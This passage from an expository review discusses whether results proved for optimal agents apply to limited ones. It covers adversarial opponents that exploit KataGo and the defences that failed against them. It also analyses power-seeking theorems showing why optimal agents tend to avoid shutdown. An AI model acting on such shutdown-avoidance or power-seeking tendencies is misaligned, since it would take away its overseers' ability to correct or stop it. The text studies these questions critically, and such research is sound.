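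Some versions of the problem have no general solution. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan of unlimited length reaches its goal with more than a given probability, and that no algorithm can always find an approximate answer either. Discounting makes approximation possible because the agent can ignore rewards far enough in the future, but the search may still take exponential time.

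These hardness results concern the worst case. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi showed in 2022 that planning becomes much easier if observations are informative enough to distinguish different beliefs about the state. A short record of recent events is then almost as good as a complete one. The hardness results show that growing capacity will not bring the optimum within reach everywhere, but an agent in a particular warehouse may never meet one of the hard problems.

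### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Go programs have been far better than any human since about 2017, but KataGo, one of the strongest, was still far from perfect in 2022. That year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Their best opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat that opponent. It won by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo evaluates very inaccurately. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the group, learned the approach and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

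More computation per move reduced KataGo's weakness but did not remove it. The trained opponent still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and such positions rarely arose. A learner that weights situations by how often it meets them can do very well on average and still play terribly in rare ones. This hardly matters in ordinary games, but an opponent that seeks out the rare positions can make them common. A program's average results are therefore weak evidence of how close it is to the optimal policy.

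Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the weakness, put another version through repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and built a program with a different type of network. Some of these defences worked against the original opponents, but none withstood opponents freshly trained against it. Most of the new opponents had found variants of the same weakness. KataGo's developers have kept adding such positions to its training, so the current program should be harder to beat in the known ways, but the published evidence gives little reason to expect it to resist new attacks.

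### Whether large networks keep learning

If the optimum stays out of reach, an agent may have to keep learning throughout its life, so its network must remain able to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that standard training methods may gradually destroy this ability. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units prevented the decline. The networks in these experiments were small by current standards.

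The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forget less of an old task while learning a new one. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues took language models of up to ten billion parameters and trained them further on new text. By raising the learning rate again at the start and mixing in some of the old text, they got their models to match ones retrained from scratch on the old and new text combined, with much less computation. But Jacob Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer initial training can make a model harder to adapt. After the same further training, a billion-parameter model initially trained on 3 trillion word fragments did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than one initially trained on 2.3 trillion.

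So greater size seems to reduce forgetting, and careful training can update a large model at least a few times. But that is far fewer than thousands of task changes, and a model that forgets less may still lose its ability to learn.

A model may also adapt without changing its weights. In the ARC games, Astra wrote notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand of its own, and used them to play games it had never seen. A defender of the big world hypothesis could count this as learning that continues in memory. If so, the success of models with fixed weights in such tests doesn't show that an agent can stop learning.

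### Measurements that could settle it

The dispute is partly about rates of growth. Suppose the cleaning robot from the earlier example now works in a building with 100 floors and can store 10 floor plans. It moves to a random floor every 50 days and still loses two days of work whenever it learns a plan. If it stops learning after its first ten plans, it is useless on the other 90 floors. If it keeps replacing old plans with new ones, it loses only two days on most moves.

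| Plans stored | Floors | Useful days if it stops learning | Useful days if it keeps learning | Benefit of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 96% | 86 points |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 98% | 48 points |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 96% | 86 points |

In a fixed building, more memory removes the benefit of continued learning. If the building grows as fast as the memory, the benefit stays the same. An experiment could measure how far agents of increasing size fall short of the optimal policy and how much they benefit from continued learning, first in a fixed environment and then in one that grows.

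*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes part of such a test. It plots the lowest error that an agent of each capacity can achieve and asks for environments in which more capacity always brings a substantial improvement. Earlier work on neural networks found that error often follows a power law,

$$\mathcal{L}(c)\propto c^{-k}$$

where $c$ is capacity. With $k = 1$, every doubling of capacity halves the error, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 and so on. The paper describes its criterion as "no diminishing returns", which is true of the proportional gains, although each halving removes less error than the one before. An agent in such an environment never reaches zero error, but it may come close enough for any practical purpose.

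A simulator that guarantees this curve would be useful for comparing agents. It couldn't show that the curve also holds in the real world, because its designers would have built the curve in.

Measuring the gap also requires knowing the optimum or having a good substitute for it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* simulates heating and cooling in buildings and uses an agent with ten simulated years of practice as its reference. In one building, a simple thermostat rule kept the temperature in range as reliably as this reference and caused slightly lower emissions (19.74 tonnes a year against 19.75), so an agent could match the reference there by doing no better than the thermostat.

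Go offers a better measure, because researchers can train a new opponent against each program. The more that opponent wins, the further the program must be from perfect play. On small boards with known solutions, researchers could check how much weakness these opponents fail to expose. They could then test whether the weakness shrinks as programs grow, both when the opponents' computation stays fixed and when it grows at the same rate as the programs.

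Outside games, one could test whether the limits are temporary by freezing a model every year and comparing it a year later with a copy that had kept learning. The tasks should depend on recent events and on what other agents do, such as setting prices or detecting fraud. If the limits are temporary, the frozen model's disadvantage should shrink towards zero as models get larger.

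## Do results proved for optimal agents hold for limited ones?

If agents in large worlds always fall short of the optimal policy, a theorem about optimal policies may not describe any real machine. People still apply such theorems to trained systems. The best-known example is a proof about power, which they often cite as a reason to expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown.

### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

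Suppose a robot stands between two doors and will stay forever in whichever room it chooses. The left door opens into room A, and the right door opens into a hallway that leads to rooms B and C. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, and the three rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. A robot that maximises its average reward goes right unless A is the best room. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the robot goes right two times in three.

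*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for finite MDPs. (This is Alexander Turner, not the Turner of the earlier grid simulations.) It describes each long-run behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each state, and compares a large set of such behaviours with a small one. The theorem's symmetry condition is that the large set must contain a copy of the small one, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every behaviour in the small set into one in the large set. In the example, swapping A and B turns "stay in A" into "stay in B". The agent's other potentially optimal long-run behaviours must also share no states with the behaviours in these two sets.

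The conclusion is that most reward functions favour the large set. Here "most" means that if the rewards in any assignment are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles make only the large set optimal as make only the small set optimal. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the three rooms, A gets the 10 in two of the six shuffles, and B or C gets it in the other four.

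Shutdown is like room A because it is a single state the agent can't leave. If the agent can instead settle in any of several other states, most shuffles make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A move to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, a move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but is optimal only one time in three.

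The tendency also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the hallway gives a reward too, drawn in the same way. A robot with discount factor γ then goes right with probability 1/2 + γ/6. This is close to 67 per cent when γ is near 1, 58 per cent when γ = 0.5, and 50 per cent when γ = 0 and only the next reward counts. Agents with little data, which often do best with a low γ, would therefore show less of the tendency. Turner and colleagues prove another theorem that covers every discount factor, but it needs a stricter symmetry, in which the copied behaviours match step by step.

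### Robots that don't choose the best room

The tendency doesn't depend on optimality alone. The table shows how often different robots go right when each room's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| How the robot decides | Goes right |
|---|---|
| picks the best room | 67% |
| picks a room at random, favouring better ones | 67% |
| picks any room at random | 67% |
| picks the worst room | 67% |
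| tosses a coin between the doors | 50% |
| assumes it will choose at random in the hallway | 50% |
| goes left whenever this loses at most 0.1 | 57% |
| goes left whenever this loses at most 0.2 | 47% |

The first four robots choose a room and then take the door that leads to it. They distinguish A, B and C only by their rewards, so on average each room gets a third of the choices. The coin-tossing robot chooses a door instead. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

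The robot in the sixth row expects to gain nothing from its choice in the hallway, so it compares A with the average of B and C. This can even bias it towards the left. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, it goes right in only two of the six shuffles.

The last two rows show that low regret preserves the tendency only if the regret is small enough. Adding more rooms on the right would help preserve it. With nine of them, an optimal robot goes right 90 per cent of the time, and a robot that goes left whenever doing so loses at most 0.1 still goes right 80 per cent of the time.

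Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. Consider a decision rule with adjustable settings θ, such as a reward function, and let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that it ends up in a set of outcomes $X$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for any settings that favour $A$, there are $n$ shuffles that make it favour $B$. The shuffled settings must be allowed, and no two of them may coincide, even if they come from different original settings. Then, among all the shuffles of any θ,

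$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta' : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}$$

The proof is a counting argument. Every setting that favours $A$ can be shuffled into $n$ settings that favour $B$, and none is counted twice. If $A$ is shutdown and $B$ contains 999 other outcomes, at most about one shuffle in a thousand favours shutdown.

The theorem covers any rule that chooses among outcomes based only on their expected utilities, including satisficing. It doesn't cover a robot that always goes left, because changing the reward wouldn't change its choice.

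### Options that a limited agent can't use

An option is useful only if the agent can find it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with an agent that has a huge number of actions. Half of them lead left, where the agent can easily reach either of two outcomes. The other half lead right, where there are three outcomes, but two of these each require one exact action that the agent would almost never find.

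If the rewards for all five outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, an optimal agent goes right three times in five. A limited agent that can reach only the three easy outcomes, two of which are on the left, goes left two times in three. A limited agent can therefore have the opposite tendency from an optimal one in the same environment, even if it makes the best use of what it knows.

Limited exploration has a similar effect in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past deadly traps to collect treasure. Far more outcomes are possible outside the first room than inside it, so leaving is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to the outcomes outside. They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable and, more speculatively,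 that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. On this view, the theorem may fail for today's weak agents but still hold for stronger ones.

### From reward functions to trained agents

Training is supposed to make an agent's goals resemble what the designer wants, so those goals aren't random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Many reward functions may meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that always found it could have learned to seek either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

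They assume that the agent's goal is a random draw from these reward functions. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down but can't return to any state it visited in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so any rearrangement of those rewards is also consistent with its training. If there are $n$ states that the agent can reach and revisit often enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the possible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is 90 per cent.

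"Often enough" means the discounted number of visits is more than one. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, whether the state meets this condition depends on how far away it is. With a discount factor of 0.5, the state must be a single step away. With 0.9 it can be up to 22 steps away, and with 0.99 up to 459. The result is therefore weaker for short-sighted agents.

The proof also assumes that no state has a negative reward and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Without the first assumption, an agent that loses a point at every step, like the one in Acrobot, would have a reason to end the run as soon as possible. Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions as simplifications that future work should relax. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally for its learned goal even in unfamiliar situations, but a limited agent may be competent only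 in situations like those it trained on.

Turner himself later raised a more basic objection in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner and Tadepalli cite. He argued that reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become what the network pursues. He has since said that the power-seeking paper may mislead people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what training produces.

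This objection seems right about the original theorem, which covers only agents that maximise their reward function. Retargetability avoids part of the objection, because it depends only on how the trained agent's behaviour would change if the designer shuffled the rewards. But whether a particular training method responds to shuffled rewards in the required way is an empirical question, which researchers could test by training many copies of an agent on differently shuffled rewards and counting how many avoid shutdown.

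Even a reliable tendency across shuffles might not predict what one agent will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some shuffles are much more likely than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, and the tendency then can't be used to predict its behavior. According to the paper, the tendency should be more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

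### Theorems that allow for mistakes

Other theorems assume from the start that the agent makes mistakes, but limit how bad these can be. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. A causal model describes which quantities influence which others, so it can predict the effect of changing one of them. Their theorem assumes that

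- the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis;
- the best policy depends on how likely the various states of the environment are;
- the agent knows which change has occurred, and its regret is at most δ after every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them.

A local intervention sets a quantity to a fixed value, or transforms it by a rule that depends on nothing else. For almost all such problems, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model may omit weak causal links.

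Decisions can reveal a probability. For example, suppose an inspector guesses whether a part is faulty and earns 1 point for being right. One part in five is faulty, so the inspector should guess "sound". If someone replaces a random share $q$ of the parts with faulty ones and tells the inspector the value of $q$, the best guess switches to "faulty" when $q$ reaches 37.5 per cent, because half of all parts are then faulty. An observer can infer from this switch that one part in five was faulty originally. If the inspector is allowed to score up to 0.1 points less on average than the best guess would, the switch could come anywhere between 31 and 44 per cent, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere between 11 and 27 per cent.

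Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. But their assumptions exclude ordinary MDPs, where the agent's actions change the state. They expect the theorem to extend to such problems but haven't proved it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their environment. The environment must have finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other, and its rules must not change. The agent must have at least two actions and choose without randomness. It receives goals made up of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every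 transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for a true probability of 0.5.

| Sub-goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal a great deal, provided it handles long enough goals. (The limit of 0.71 is uninformative, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5.)

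The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the can-collecting robot must search 100 times on a low charge, and each search ends in a rescue half the time. The robot can aim for at most $k$ rescues or for more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one of these aims. An optimal robot aims for more than $k$ when $k$ is 49 or less, and for at most $k$ when $k$ is 50 or more. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose either aim when $k$ is between 48 and 51, but outside that range it must choose as the optimal robot does. The value of $k$ at which the robot switches aims therefore shows that the chance of a rescue is close to one half.

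A robot that tosses a coin to choose its aim would reveal nothing, but its failure rate on these goals would be at most 0.5 because it picks the better aim half the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, but only if their failure rate is below 0.5. It also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle and covers environments that the agent can see only in part.

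The theorem does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action without having learned the transition probabilities. Its choices can show which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either one is.

They also tested agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumption. In random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the conclusion doesn't depend on a strict limit on failure for every goal, at least in small environments.

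### World models and limited memory

These theorems allow for imperfect performance, but an agent with little memory may be unable to meet their assumptions. Suppose there are 1,000 states with 10 actions in each, and every action leads to one of two states with an unknown probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 on goals with 101 sub-goals must have learned all 10,000 probabilities to within 0.1. Each probability has at least five possible values far enough apart that each requires a different policy, so the agent needs at least 10,000 × log₂ 5, or about 23,000, bits of memory to store what it has learned.

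An agent with less memory can't be general in this sense, but it can still do well at some tasks, as can an agent with one of Grimm and colleagues' small models. Richens and colleagues conclude that when an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, it will need to learn while it acts. This conclusion supports the case for tracking in large worlds.

Readers sometimes apply the result more widely than its assumptions allow. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites a 2025 proof of this kind as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. But an agent working on a computer usually sees only part of the system and may not be able to recover a file it has deleted, and the theorem covers neither case. The theorem also shows only that an observer could extract a model from the agent's policy, not that the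 agent uses one to plan.

### What to check in a proof

Before applying a theorem to a limited agent, readers can check whether the proof assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, that it has low regret, or only that the way it decides has a certain symmetry.

A result whose proof assumes exact optimality may not hold for an agent that makes mistakes. For example, potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change how a learner with limited experience behaves, which is why designers use it.

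If a proof assumes low regret, whether its result holds for a limited agent depends on which situations the regret bound covers. The Go program KataGo would meet a bound on average regret in ordinary games, but not one that applied to every position.

If a proof uses only a symmetry, its result may also hold for agents that aren't optimal. But it may not hold if something makes the agent treat similar outcomes differently, such as poor exploration, a short planning horizon, or training that succeeds in giving the agent the designer's goals.
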